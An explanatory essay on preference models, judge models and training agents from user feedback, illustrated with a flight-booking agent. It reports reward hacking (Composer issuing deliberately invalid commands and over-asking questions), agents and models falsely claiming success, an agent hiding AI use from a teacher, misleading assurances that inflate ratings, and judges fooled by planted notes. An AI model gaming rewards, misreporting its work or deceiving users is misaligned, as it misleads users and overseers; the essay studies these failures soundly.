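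Siththaranjan and colleagues showed that when there are more than two options, ordinary preference learning under hidden context ranks them by a voting rule called the Borda count. An option's rank depends on how often it would beat the others, averaged over the people in the data. This can be a reasonable way to settle a vote, but it differs from maximising average benefit, and developers may not realise they have chosen it.

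The proposed remedy is to estimate a range of scores for each attempt. A wide range suggests that the choices depend on something missing from the data, and a cautious agent can then give more weight to the low end. In the flight example, A's effect ranges from +1 to −10 while B's stays at 0, so the cautious agent books B without needing to know which group a traveller belongs to.

The agent does better still if it knows which group the traveller belongs to. A context-conditioned preference model scores the trajectory together with facts about the situation, such as whether the traveller has an appointment the next morning. The agent can then book A for the 60 and B for the 40, for an average gain of 0.6 per traveller, compared with 0 if it always booked B. If the agent has to ask the traveller, asking is worthwhile as long as the time and annoyance reduce that gain by less than 0.6.

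A context-conditioned model needs comparisons that record the relevant facts, so someone has to decide in advance which facts might matter. A personal model learns from one person's choices, and there are usually few of them. If a traveller picks the cheaper of two flights in seven out of ten comparisons, that is only weak evidence that they prefer cheap flights, because someone with no preference would have a 17% chance of picking the cheaper one at least seven times. Personal models therefore usually learn general patterns from many people, then adjust them using a small amount of information about the individual.

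Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) describe such a system in *Echo-N1*, for a chatbot companion made by the company NatureSelect. They argue that paid raters asked to judge an empathetic reply would drift towards their own preferences, and that the same reply may seem intrusive to a reserved person and natural to an outgoing one. They therefore started with real conversations between pairs of annotators, who talked over four or five days. A language model then inferred each person's personality, preferences and sensitivities from the conversation, and wrote five possible replies, graded from 1 to 5 from that person's point of view. The annotator from the conversation then checked the results.

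The company reports large improvements in empathy and naturalness, partly on an evaluation it designed itself. Chatting with a companion is also very different from booking flights, where the relevant fact may be a wedding the traveller has never mentioned. The agent might learn about the wedding by asking, but it can't infer it from the traveller's personality.

### What strong optimisation does to errors

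Errors in a score do more damage once training searches for high scores. Suppose 16 attempts are equally good, and the preference model's score for each has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the 16 scores will exceed the true value by about 1.8 on average. With 1,000 attempts, the excess is about 3.2. Real errors are often worse than random ones because they follow patterns that a policy can learn.

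Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used a large preference model as a stand-in for people and called its scores the gold scores. It labelled comparisons, smaller proxy models learned from those labels, and the researchers then optimised against the proxies. As optimisation continued, the proxy's score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. When the method was to generate many answers and keep the one that the proxy scored highest, the gold score followed this curve:

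gain in gold score = d(α − βd)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, α reflects how useful the proxy is at first, and β reflects how quickly its errors outweigh that usefulness. If α is 1 and β is 0.1, the gain peaks at 2.5 when d is 5 and returns to zero when d is 10. For reinforcement learning, the formula d(α − β log d) fitted the results. Larger proxies and more comparisons improved the results. The drift penalty did not improve the gold score at a given amount of drift, so in these experiments it had much the same effect as stopping early.

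The gold model was itself a preference model, so the curve leaves out errors that a proxy would share with real raters, such as failing to notice a discarded error message. The curves also come from 2022 models, but the general pattern has held up. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found a similar decline with DPO and related methods. Oprea and Bâra conclude in their literature review that combining several preference models, or averaging their weights, makes scores more robust but still leaves weaknesses that a policy can exploit.

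Zhang and colleagues found such a weakness in a second reward model, which they had trained to tell human messages from machine-written ones. When the model scored replies without the preceding conversation, it overfitted to style, which led to replies that sounded human but did not fit the conversation. They added examples with a machine-written last reply, and others with a user's message swapped in from a different conversation, so that the model's scores had to depend on whether the reply made sense.

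Oprea and Bâra gave the preference model explicit measurements of length, refusal, toxicity and similarity to the request. Their best model scored 0.84 on the measure where no model had previously reached 0.74. Each measurement had a weak effect by itself and combinations mattered more, so subtracting points only for length may leave much of the problem in place.

Judge models have exploitable errors too. Subramanian (2026), in *To Jev or Not to Jev*, compared general language models with 14 decision models, which return probabilities for fixed questions without writing any text. One test added a note to the wrong answer saying that someone had checked it and found it correct. The note reversed 17% to 49% of the correct verdicts for nine of the decision models, but no more than 2.3% for GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5. However, rewriting the better answer to sound angry, without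 changing its content, changed 69% to 91% of these three models' verdicts.

Subramanian did not train any policy against these judges, so the figures only show what a policy could exploit. They suggest that a more capable judge is not necessarily safe to train against, and that a travel agent may score higher for a polite confirmation than for a better booking.

Selection is much more reliable when there is a known answer to check against. Subramanian had judges pick the best of 16 answers to questions with a single correct solution, where a random pick would be right about 41% of the time. Without reasoning first, GPT-5.6 picked a correct answer for 74% of questions. When the decision models instead checked each answer against a reference solution written by GPT-5.6, they picked a correct one for 87% to 93% of questions. But on tasks that depended on following precise instructions, one small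 decision model was right only 28% of the time with a reference, compared with 50% with a checklist. Some requests, such as moving a flight "as cheaply as you can", also have no reference solution.

### Judging long trajectories

Long trajectories are harder to judge because the decisive detail may be a single line among dozens of steps. *Aligning Agents via Planning* introduces Plan-RewardBench, which tests whether preference models and judge models can pick the better of two trajectories that respond to the same request with the same tools. The tasks cover harmful requests, requests for which the tools are missing or irrelevant, complicated plans, and recovery from errors. Interactions range from 2 to 64 turns and average 10.6.

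The researchers tried to prevent a judge from succeeding by looking at length or formatting. About 70% of the trajectories came from ordinary runs by various models, including their natural mistakes. The researchers made the rest by introducing errors. In some cases, they took a good trajectory and changed the agent's messages but not the tool calls or results. The edited agent might, for example, rely on a constraint that the user had since changed. A judge can catch this only by comparing the agent's messages with the rest of the trajectory.

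Three language models scored each trajectory, and the benchmark excludes cases that were still ambiguous after a further review. Two people then independently judged 291 of the pairs. Their agreement (Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect) was 0.86 for harmful requests and 0.71 for complicated plans. All three types of evaluator in the study had substantial difficulty, and they did much worse on long trajectories. Since the two people also agreed least about complicated plans, some of the difficulty probably lies in deciding what a good plan is.

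*AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 judge models against expert reviews of agents that use websites. Six experts reviewed 1,302 trajectories and recorded whether the agent had succeeded, caused unintended side effects or repeated itself without making progress. No judge model had a precision above 70%, so at least 30 of every 100 trajectories that a judge marked as successful had failed. An agent trained on those trajectories would learn to repeat the failures.

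The judge's mistakes often came from relying on the agent's account. A user asked one agent to buy the cheapest cereal with a cartoon character on the box. The agent put it in the basket and stopped, but the judge wrote that the agent had completed the purchase. Another agent failed several times to apply a search filter and then claimed success, and the judge repeated the claim. This resembles the problem with the installation log, except that here the agent's account hid the failure.

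Such errors can also rank agents in the wrong order. On WebArena, one of the five sets of tasks, the experts found that an agent running on GPT-4o succeeded 42% of the time and one running on Qwen2.5-VL 33%. A GPT-4o judge estimated 50% for the GPT-4o agent and 53% for the Qwen2.5-VL agent. The benchmark's automatic rules also put Qwen2.5-VL ahead, at 30% to 26%, because they often rejected correct work over trivial differences in wording.

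Newer judges do better. Subramanian tested several on 292 of these trajectories, 32% of which were successful. In the table, recall is the share of successful trajectories that the judge recognised as successful. F1 combines precision and recall, and is high only when both are high.

| Judge | Precision for success | Recall for success | F1 for side effects | F1 for repetition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
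| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 89% | 35% | 34% | 84% |
| GPT-5.6 without reasoning | 77% | 63% | 29% | 88% |
| GPT-5.6 with reasoning | 81% | 65% | 27% | 89% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 with reasoning | 89% | 54% | 30% | 90% |

The 2025 limit of 70% precision therefore no longer holds, although the newer test used fewer trajectories and gave the judges different information. The higher precision came with many missed successes, between a third and two thirds of the total. This may be a good tradeoff for choosing training examples, because a missed success only wastes an attempt, but it is a worse one for estimating how often an agent succeeds.

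Side effects remain the clearest weakness. In the 2025 study, about 93% of the side effects a GPT-4o mini judge flagged were false alarms. Scores in the newer test are better but still low, and they are imprecise because only 19 trajectories had side effects. A judge can see repetition in the list of steps and can learn from the request what success would be, but a side effect can be almost anything the user did not ask for. An agent that moves the flight to Friday might also cancel a seat reservation or sign the traveller up for a newsletter, and the final confirmation page may show neither.

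If the developer has access to the traveller's account, a program can catch some of these changes by comparing the account before and after the attempt, but someone still has to decide which changes are harmful.

### Whether preferences are the right target

Even a perfect preference model would only capture what people prefer, and some philosophers and computer scientists think this is the wrong goal. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) that people form preferences from values and reasons, and that a ranking discards most of that content. People may also have values they cannot put on a single scale. The paper proposes that AI systems should instead follow standards suited to their social role, such as general-purpose assistant, and that the people affected should negotiate and agree on those standards.

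In the flight example, the relevant role is travel agent. A good travel agent warns the traveller about a tight connection, keeps to the budget and doesn't lie to the airline, whatever the traveller prefers. A personal preference model would accurately learn that the traveller liked the fare from the false student discount, but the comparisons leave out the airline's preferences. Adding them would not fully solve the problem, because a large enough saving for the traveller could still outweigh the airline's loss in the total score, whereas a standard can rule out the lie regardless of the saving.

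Defenders of preference learning can reply that people also disagree about how to apply standards to particular cases. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite research which found that raters have considerable discretion in interpreting written principles and often reach different judgements. For example, "Warn the customer about a tight connection" does not specify whether 50 minutes is tight. Asking people who know the role to compare real attempts is a practical way to find out how they would apply the standard. The rater then answers "Which attempt better meets the standard?" instead of "Which do you prefer?", but the developer can fit a model to the answers with the same mathematics.

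The two kinds of data may already be mixed. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also cite experiments in which people who knew their answers would train an AI system sometimes set aside their own judgement to teach it a norm. Lang and colleagues note that raters may follow a written constitution or specification. Many supposed preferences may therefore combine judgements about how an agent should behave with personal taste, in unknown proportions.

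On this reply, comparisons still count as evidence, but preferences are no longer the final authority. The reply is much more convincing for some decisions than for others. Once the traveller knows about the 35 minutes, the choice between A and B is theirs, and no standard for travel agents should override it. But the traveller does not get to decide whether the agent may invent a student discount, so a developer should not leave that decision to a score that can rise with the traveller's satisfaction.

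## What does keeping people in the training loop add?

A preference model is most reliable for the kind of behaviour its raters saw, and training moves the agent away from that behaviour. Suppose every booking in the original comparisons used a single ticket. The preference model learns that low fares are good, and the agent starts combining tickets from two airlines to save money. If the first flight is late, the second airline may owe the traveller nothing. The preference model has to extrapolate from single-ticket bookings, so it will probably score the new ones highly because their fares are low. A drift penalty reduces this problem but also limits how much the agent can improve. With people in the loop, raters judge the two-ticket bookings soon after the agent starts making them, and the developer refits the preference model to those judgements.

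### Robots and Atari games in 2017

Christiano and colleagues ran such a loop on simulated robots and Atari games, with three processes in parallel. In the first, the agent practised, and reinforcement learning trained it to score higher on the current preference model. The second sent a person pairs of one- to two-second clips from that practice, and the person picked the better clip, called them equal or declined to compare them. The third kept refitting the preference model to all the comparisons so far.

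The team fitted several preference models to different samples of the comparisons and sent people the pairs on which these models disagreed most. This was meant to save effort, but on some tasks it worked worse than choosing pairs at random. People also answered fewer questions per step as training went on, about half as many once the agent had practised for twice as many steps.

The human effort was small. Contractors took three to five seconds per comparison, and the experiments with real people needed between 30 minutes and five hours of their time. For an Atari game, the team estimated that labour cost about $36 at the US minimum wage and computing about $25. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips without a hand-written reward, from 900 comparisons that took less than an hour.

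To test whether the timing of the comparisons mattered, the team trained other agents on comparisons collected only at the start. A program with access to the true reward made these comparisons, so human error played no part. The agents did poorly. In Pong, some learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and repeated the same rally endlessly. The early clips came from an untrained agent that moved at random, so they probably contained many lost points and very little good attacking play.

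Real people were roughly half as efficient as the program on some robot tasks and equally efficient on others. They did better than the program in a driving game, where they gave the agent credit for getting closer to the cars it had to overtake. One robot's progress was irregular because a contractor didn't follow the usual labelling schedule. If judgements arrive late, they may be about behaviour the agent has already abandoned.

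### Annotators, supervisors and users

The contractors were annotators who judged the agent's new behaviour after it happened, without interacting with the agent. Each judgement was still an ordinary comparison. People can also supervise the agent while it works, or use it for their own purposes.

Researchers studied human supervision of agents before RLHF was used for language models. In TAMER, from 2009, a trainer watches the agent and signals approval or disapproval, and the agent learns to predict those signals. COACH, from 2017, accounts for how a trainer's feedback depends on the agent's current behavior. For example, a trainer may praise a beginner for a step but say nothing when an expert takes it. Christiano and colleagues objected that TAMER's tasks were much simpler than the ones they studied, and that COACH learns only while the trainer is giving feedback, which is impractical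 for games that take thousands of hours of practice. In later work on robots, people also took over the controls when a robot was about to fail, and developers used these interventions as examples of what to do in that situation.

A supervisor watching trajectory A, in which the agent books the cheap flight at once, can stop the agent just before it pays. The interruption identifies the wrong step and prevents the damage, whereas a comparison made the next day does neither. A correction such as "look for connections of at least an hour" adds what the agent should have done instead. But an interruption removes evidence, because nobody finds out whether the traveller would have caught the second flight. A supervisor who does nothing may approve of the agent's work or may have stopped paying attention.

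A supervisor can also correct a plan before the agent starts. Zhou, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight*, broke the task of specifying a website into small decisions. A person without technical knowledge chose between options or ranked them, and could answer "don't care" or "don't know". The system took each answer into account in later questions. On 37 test cases, specifications written by GPT-5 after these questions met 67% of the intended requirements, compared with 50% after an open-ended conversation and 48% without any conversation.

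The paper's headline relative gain of 54% comes from Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose score rose from 36% after open-ended conversation to 55%. Google's coding tool scored 46% without any conversation, so the relative gain over not asking was about 19%, and open-ended conversation did worse than none. A language model played the non-expert in most of these tests, with some checks by people. For the flight, an equivalent question would be "Would you accept a 35-minute connection to save 60 euros?", which a traveller can answer without knowing airline rules.

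Users may know things that annotators and supervisors don't, for example that there is a wedding on Saturday, and they live with the results of the agent's work. But they seldom set out to evaluate the agent, so developers have to interpret what users do and say.

### Cursor's five-hour cycle

Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, has trained two kinds of model on users' reactions. The first, Tab, suggests a programmer's next edit. Cursor says that Tab handled over 400 million requests a day, and that the company released new versions throughout the day, trained on which suggestions users accepted or rejected. Cursor reports that one new version made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. If the second figure is relative, programmers accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01), so the new version mostly left out suggestions they would have rejected.

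Composer, the second model, is an agent that reads files, runs commands and edits code. In March 2026, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, described a training cycle that takes about five hours:

1. The editor records how users respond to the current version of Composer.
2. Cursor collects billions of tokens (words or parts of words) from these interactions and converts the responses into rewards.
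3. It calculates how to adjust the model's weights and updates them.
4. It runs the new version on a set of tests, including its own benchmark, to look for significant regressions.
5. If the results are good, it releases the new version, which then produces the data for the next cycle.

The speed keeps the data on-policy or nearly so. Jackson and colleagues say the signal is noisy even then and needs large batches. Data from an older version of the model would make training harder and raise the risk of pushing a behaviour past the point where it helps.

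Cursor gave different users different versions of Composer 1.5 in an A/B test. The agent's edits stayed in the codebase 2.28% more often, users sent dissatisfied follow-ups 3.13% less often, and latency fell by 10.3%. These are the company's own figures, and it does not give the number of users, the margin of error or the number of training cycles. An edit may also stay because nobody has noticed its flaws. Still, the test involved real users doing their own work, which is rare in this area.

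### Two ways Composer gamed its reward

Composer needs to issue valid commands to read files or use a terminal. Cursor originally discarded any training example that contained an invalid command. Composer learned to issue an invalid command deliberately on tasks it was likely to fail, because it then avoided a negative reward.

Suppose success earns +1, failure earns −1 and a discarded attempt counts as 0. If the chance of success is p, an honest attempt is worth:

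p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−1) = 2p − 1

At a 30% chance of success, the expected reward for an honest attempt is −0.4, so the invalid command is the better choice, as it is whenever the chance of success is below 50%. A discarded example has no effect on training, but each failed honest attempt makes honest attempts on similar tasks less likely and the alternatives, including invalid commands, more likely.

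Cursor fixed this by counting broken commands as negative examples. If a broken command earns −1, an honest attempt is better whenever it has any chance of success. A similar problem arises when an agent should admit that it can't do something. If "I can't change this ticket" earns 0, the agent will give up on any task it expects to fail more than half the time. If it earns −1, the agent will never give up. At −0.6, it gives up when its chance of success is below 20%. Somebody has to choose that threshold, and it should depend on how much damage a failed attempt does.

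In the second case, Composer learned to postpone risky edits by asking clarifying questions. Part of its reward came from the edits it made, and it could not lose points for code it had not written. Cursor does want Composer to ask when a request is ambiguous, but a quirk in the reward meant that it always benefited from asking more. Jackson and colleagues noticed the problem through monitoring and changed the reward. They say the rate of editing would otherwise have fallen steeply. An AI travel agent trained in the same way might keep asking about connections, seats, luggage and meals, and never book a flight.

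Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is a bigger risk with real users, because the agent can exploit any flaw in how the company collects their responses and converts them into rewards. But they argue that it is also harder to hide, because real users complain if they don't get what they need, whereas in a simulation a cheating model just gets a higher score. They write that if the reward captures what users want, raising it must improve the model. In the second case, the reward did not capture this, and the company caught the problem by watching the rate of edits. Real use provides evidence of a hack only if the developer also tracks things the reward leaves out.

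### Ratings and reactions in chatbots

Questions can also receive too little reward. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), which describes the development of chatbots already in use, reports that users often gave no thumbs-up to an early clarifying question but did give one to the concrete answer that followed. A model that predicted thumbs-ups therefore favoured long answers over questions. In the flight example, the traveller might rate only the final confirmation, so the question that led to a better booking would receive no reward of its own.

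The developers found other biases in the same data. Thumbs-ups clustered at the ends of conversations, where thanks and flattery are common. The ratio of positive to negative ratings differed between tasks, such as romantic role-play and image generation, so a model could predict ratings by recognising the task instead of judging the reply. The model also gave too much weight to the user's mood earlier in the conversation. Its predictions still correlated well with the scores from the developers' ordinary preference model. After a failed experiment, the developers stopped using the predictions as a direct training reward and used them only as additional scores for ranking candidate replies.

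*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) trained chatbots directly on such a signal, aiming to earn the "Love" reactions that users attach to messages. Users had often given these reactions to affectionate goodbyes. The share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72% before training to 2.0% with a moderate weight on the reactions and 2.8% with a heavy weight. With the heavy weight, the model sometimes repeated "bye" over and over. Trying several weights was enough to limit the problem, but a developer can only tell which weight is right by reading the replies.

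Direct user signals can still outperform a learned model of them. In a live test of a video recommender, *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) found that training on users' behaviour raised watch time by 0.61%, compared with 0.54% for training on a reward model. Watch time, though, is much closer to what a video company wants than to what a viewer would call success.

### Learning from the next message

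A user's next message can contain more than approval or disapproval. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to classify user messages in WildChat, a collection of over a million ChatGPT conversations. About 27% were opening requests and 40% were new requests. In 26.5%, the user retried a request with feedback, and in 4.8% they retried without feedback. Only 1.25% expressed satisfaction. After the fifth turn, 83% of messages were retries with feedback.

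The team at Meta used these messages in two ways. In the first, a model used the follow-up to rewrite the reply that had disappointed the user. The rewrite and the original formed a preference pair for DPO, with the rewrite as the preferred reply. If the traveller had replied "that connection is too short", the pair would consist of the original booking and one with a longer connection. In the second, the model generated 64 replies to a request, and a reward model given a summary of the user's past preferences picked the best and worst. This second method also works when the user never followed up.

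A judge model compared the results with ChatGPT's original replies. With the first method, Llama-3.1-8B's win rate rose from 32.5% to 54.9% when the prompt also included a summary of the user. In a small study, ten people preferred the trained models to the original Llama in 73% to 74% of cases. The users in the main training data were real, but they had been reacting to ChatGPT. The researchers replaced ChatGPT's replies with Llama's, so a user's complaint might not fit the reply it was paired with.

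Much of the improvement also depended on filtering. The first method gained more than 20 points with filtering but only 2.5 without it. The filter used reward models to discard rewrites that scored lower than the original, along with other low-quality examples. These existing preference models therefore helped determine which user feedback was used, and any bias in them could affect the result.

Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, avoid the separate reward model and the rewrite. They ask how likely the model would have been to write its original reply if it had already seen the user's next message. For each token in the reply, the training signal is:

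signal = log(probability with the next message / probability without it)

Suppose the model chose the flight with the 35-minute connection with probability 0.6, and the traveller replied "I can't make that connection". Adding this reply to the prompt lowers the probability to 0.1, so the signal for that choice is log(0.1/0.6), or −1.79. The probability of the word "Friday" in the booking is 0.95 either way, so its signal is 0. Training then makes the tight connection less likely without changing the date. Many irrelevant messages also have little effect, even without a filter. When a user asked for an email and then for 27 × 4, the signal was close to zero throughout the email.

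Training on 14,000 real conversations from a selected part of WildChat raised Qwen3-8B's score on AlpacaEval, a benchmark of instruction following, from 49.3% to 51.9%. The smaller Qwen3-4B improved from 37.9% to 46.1% but lost 1.2 points on a test of mathematics and coding. When the conversations were picked at random, Qwen3-8B's AlpacaEval score rose only to 50.7%. The effect was much larger in a separate test of adapting to one user, where the win rate was over 85% after 50 interactions, but the same language model played the user and judged the replies.

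These experiments concern chatbots, but *OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies both kinds of signal to agents that use tools. After each action, a judge model reads what happened next, such as the user's reply, a test result or an error message. It rates the action as good, bad or neutral several times, and the majority rating becomes the reward. If the next message also contains a useful correction, the judge condenses it into a hint. The agent's model then calculates how likely its original response would have been with the hint, much as in the method of Kleine Buening and colleagues. For example, the reply "You should have checked the file first" produces both a negative reward and guidance about what to change.

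The main experiment used three simulated users. A student wanted homework answers that did not look AI-generated, a teaching assistant wanted detailed grading, and a teacher wanted friendly comments. When all three trained one shared model with the full method, it took an average of 10.3 sessions before its first reply suited the user three times in a row. It took 14.1 sessions with only the rewards and 29.7 with only the hints. When each user trained a separate model, the full method took 15.0 sessions, about the same as software that just stores notes about the user (15.1), so the advantage over keeping notes came from sharing the model.

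The three users had different jobs, so this experiment does not show how a shared model would handle two travellers who make the same request but want opposite things. The users' preferences, such as a minimum length or phrases like "well done!", were also easy to check. The student's agent learned to hide the use of AI from a teacher, which is a success only from the student's point of view.

### Purchases and complaints at JD.com

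In *Learning from Online User Feedback for Shopping Agents*, Zhang, Mao and colleagues (2026) trained a model on anonymised logs from a shopping agent on the Chinese site JD.com. They first used about 6,300 sessions that had ended in a purchase, and gave the model a higher reward the closer it placed the purchased product to the top of its list. They then trained it on users' follow-up remarks, which a language model had sorted into types. In about two thirds of the usable cases, the user added a requirement that the agent could have inferred from their profile, the conversation or common sense. Only 8% were explicit complaints that the agent had ignored an earlier requirement.

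Training raised the share of test sessions in which the model ranked the purchased product first from 27% to 42%. The share of new replies judged by another model to have resolved the complaint rose from about 54.5% to 60.2%. Training on purchases mainly improved the ranking, while training on remarks did more to improve the replies. Both tests used old logs, so no shopper tried the trained agent. The ranking test also counts every product except the purchased one as wrong, even if the shopper would have preferred another.

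One of the paper's examples casts doubt on the second result. A shopper wanted only outfits that could arrive the same day, but the original agent listed several that would arrive the next day. The shopper left without replying or buying, which the researchers counted as a complete rejection. The trained model claimed to have selected outfits for same-day arrival, and the judge marked the problem as resolved. But its list included two brands from the original list that had been marked for next-day delivery. The model may only have learned to claim that it had met the shopper's request.

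The studies differ in whose feedback they used and whose behaviour it concerned:

| Study | Who gave the feedback | Whose behaviour they reacted to | How the researchers tested the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jackson and colleagues | Real programmers | The agent in training | Live A/B test |
| Jin and colleagues, chat | Real ChatGPT users | ChatGPT | Judge models and ten people |
| Kleine Buening and colleagues, chat | Real ChatGPT users | ChatGPT | Automatic benchmarks |
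| Wang and colleagues, personal agents | Simulated users | The agent in training | Simulated sessions |
| Zhang and colleagues | Real shoppers | An agent already in use | Old logs and a judge model |

Only Cursor's experiment had real users react to the agent being trained. The other experiments provide good evidence that follow-up messages contain useful information, but weaker evidence that keeping real people in the training loop will continue to correct an agent as its behaviour changes.

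### Cost, delay and noise

The 2017 experiments were cheap because anyone could compare two short clips in a few seconds. If a travel expert needs ten minutes to compare two bookings properly, 5,500 comparisons would take more than 900 hours. Developers spend much less per interaction on feedback from users, but the users give up their time and have to deal with the agent's mistakes.

The delay before feedback grows as tasks get longer. Jackson and colleagues say that Composer usually receives feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit. They expect future agents to work for several hours between messages from the user, so feedback will be rarer but will concern a finished result. The consequences of a flight booking can take days to appear. If the agent books on Monday at noon and the traveller misses the connection on Friday at noon, a company that updates its model every five hours may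 have replaced it 19 times. The company can wait for the outcome and train on an old version's behaviour, or train sooner on the traveller's first impression.

Noisy data gives companies with many users an advantage. Suppose 80% of edits normally stay in the codebase, and a new version raises this by 2.28%, to about 81.8%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, a company needs about 7,300 independent edits from each version. Cursor can presumably collect that many quickly. A travel firm with 50 bookings a day would need about 290 days to test a similar improvement.

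### Who answers, and who bears the mistakes

Most users don't say whether the agent succeeded, so developers have to decide how to interpret silence. Suppose 80 of 100 travellers are satisfied and two of them say so, while ten of the 20 dissatisfied travellers complain and the other ten leave without comment. Counting only explicit feedback gives a satisfaction rate of 17%, while counting silence as approval gives 90%. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes an open system for training code suggestions. The system counts a suggestion as rejected if the programmer has not accepted it within ten seconds, so a programmer who stops to read it carefully may be counted as rejecting it.

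Frequent users supply more data than occasional ones, and those who gave up on the agent supply none. Jin and colleagues found that training on data from 1,268 users produced a better model than training on a similar amount of data from only ten. But even in a large group, the majority's preferences can outweigh a minority's. In a sample of WildChat users, 60% preferred expert-level answers and 24% preferred answers for beginners. People who never use the agent, such as airline staff, may not appear in the data.

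The messages that help most are often private. An agent that reads "I can't miss this, my sister is getting married" learns how much the connection matters, but also learns something about the traveller's family. Kleine Buening and colleagues call for transparency, consent and governance when companies train on such conversations. They also warn that users could steer a model towards unsafe behaviour over many conversations, because their method cannot distinguish helpful feedback from malicious feedback. If many people share the model, other users may be harmed too. Deleting a person's messages from the logs later does not remove their effect on the weights. Wang and colleagues connect each personal device to the training server through a confidential interface, but the conversations still go to that server, so privacy depends on who runs it.

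An agent that learns while people use it also makes mistakes that affect them. With the earlier figures of one missed connection in twenty and 400 euros for each, travellers would miss about 50 connections and lose about 20,000 euros while the agent learned from 1,000 tight bookings. Cursor's tests before each release may catch a version that has become worse in a familiar way, but a new kind of mistake can reach users and remain until somebody notices it. Requiring a person to approve every payment would prevent many of these losses but use up much of the time the agent was supposed to save. Practising on simulated users avoids both the losses and the time spent on approvals, although Jackson and colleagues consider a programmer much harder to simulate than the programmer's computer.

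## When does a user's approval fail to track what helped the user?

A traveller who rates an agent right after booking a flight doesn't yet know whether the booking was a good one. The rating is therefore partly a prediction, and the traveller bases much of it on what the agent has said. The agent can earn a higher rating by finding a better flight or by making the same flight sound better.

### How an assurance beats a better flight

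Suppose that making a connection is worth 1 to the traveller and missing it is worth −2. If the chance of making it is p, a booking with a tight connection is worth:

p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−2) = 3p − 2

The agent says that 35 minutes is plenty of time to make the connection, so the traveller believes the chance of making it is 95%, when it is actually 60%. In another trajectory, the agent books a slower flight and describes it honestly, and the traveller correctly values it at 0.7.

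| Booking | Value the traveller expects on Monday | Average value after the trip |
|---|---|---|
| Tight connection, with the assurance | 0.85 | −0.2 |
| Slower flight, honestly described | 0.7 | 0.7 |

A reward based on Monday's ratings favours the tight connection, but that connection is the better choice only if it works more than 90% of the time. If the agent had given the true chance, the traveller would have valued the tight connection at −0.2. The agent's assurance raises that value by 1.05 without changing the flight, so training will reinforce the assurance.

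Raters who cannot see a discarded error message are missing part of what the agent did. This traveller may have read every word and still misjudge whether the agent helped, because that depends on what happens on Friday.

Asking travellers for feedback after the trip doesn't help if the developer only counts votes, because votes don't show how much each traveller gained or lost. Of 100 travellers who book the tight connection, 60 make it and would choose it again, so it wins 60 to 40 even if the 40 who miss it lose far more than the others gain. Feedback after the event has to reflect the size of the loss, or each rater has to consider several possible outcomes.

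### Foresight and hindsight value

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, propose a training method based on this difference. The name stands for Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation, and Liang and colleagues published the paper in the Findings of the Association for Computational Linguistics in July 2026. They define two values for a user who has just finished talking to an AI system:

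foresight value = average of U(s, z), with s drawn from the user's beliefs

hindsight value = average of U(s, z), with s drawn from a world model

Here s is the state of the world when the conversation ends, including facts the user doesn't know, and z is the user's state of mind. U(s, z) is the total reward the user can expect from then on, with later rewards discounted. A world model predicts what happens next, and in these experiments it is a language model.

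The user's state of mind affects both values because it influences what the user does. For example, a traveller who believes the agent's assurance will book the tight connection. But in the hindsight value, that belief has no effect on whether the first flight lands on time. To keep the belief from influencing the predicted arrival, the developer can leave the conversation out of the world model's prompt. The world model may still be wrong about the flight, but the agent cannot change that prediction by sounding confident.

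A simulation has to stop at some point, so Liang and colleagues also calculate how much the remaining future could matter. If the simulation covers N steps, the later steps can change the difference in value between two policies by at most:

γ^(N+1) × (highest reward − lowest reward) / (1 − γ)

With a discount factor γ of 0.9 and rewards between −1 and 1, the limit is 18 for N = 0, about 6.3 for N = 10 and about 0.09 for N = 50. The formula covers only consequences after the simulation ends, not mistakes within the simulation.

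### Simulated customers and 200 real participants

Liang and colleagues tested the method on chatbots that help people shop, choose a restaurant or pick an online course. Each setting had ten categories, such as televisions and laptops for shopping. In each case, the chatbot had information on the prices and eight features of three options, though some details were unspecified. The customer needed one particular feature and had to ask about it.

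Llama-3.1-70B, a large open model, played the customer. It talked to the chatbots of two shops, decided whether to buy anything, and picked the shop with the better service. With immediate feedback, it picked without any information about how the purchase had turned out. With partial hindsight, it first received information about the item it had bought, and with oracle hindsight it received full information. The same model also simulated the outcomes. For each setting, the researchers collected 10,000 comparisons for training and 1,000 for validation, and used them to train the smaller Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B.

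They measured the customer's true utility separately. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying an item without the required feature scored −1. For a suitable item, the score was the lowest price among the suitable options divided by the price paid. For example, if two televisions had the required screen and the customer bought the one for $1,860 instead of the one for $1,438, the utility was 0.77.

Llama-2-7B trained by reinforcement learning on immediate feedback received an average rating of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but its true utility was −0.71, so at least 71% of the simulated customers must have bought something that lacked the feature they needed. Training on feedback given with partial hindsight produced a rating of 0.41 and a utility of 0.18. When the small chatbot model also simulated the outcomes, which it did less accurately, the utility was still 0.12. This supports the claim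 that an imperfect world model can help as long as the chatbot cannot influence it.

Immediate feedback did less damage with DPO, where utility was −0.51. In the restaurant and course settings, as in the shop, immediate feedback raised satisfaction but lowered utility, while hindsight feedback raised utility.

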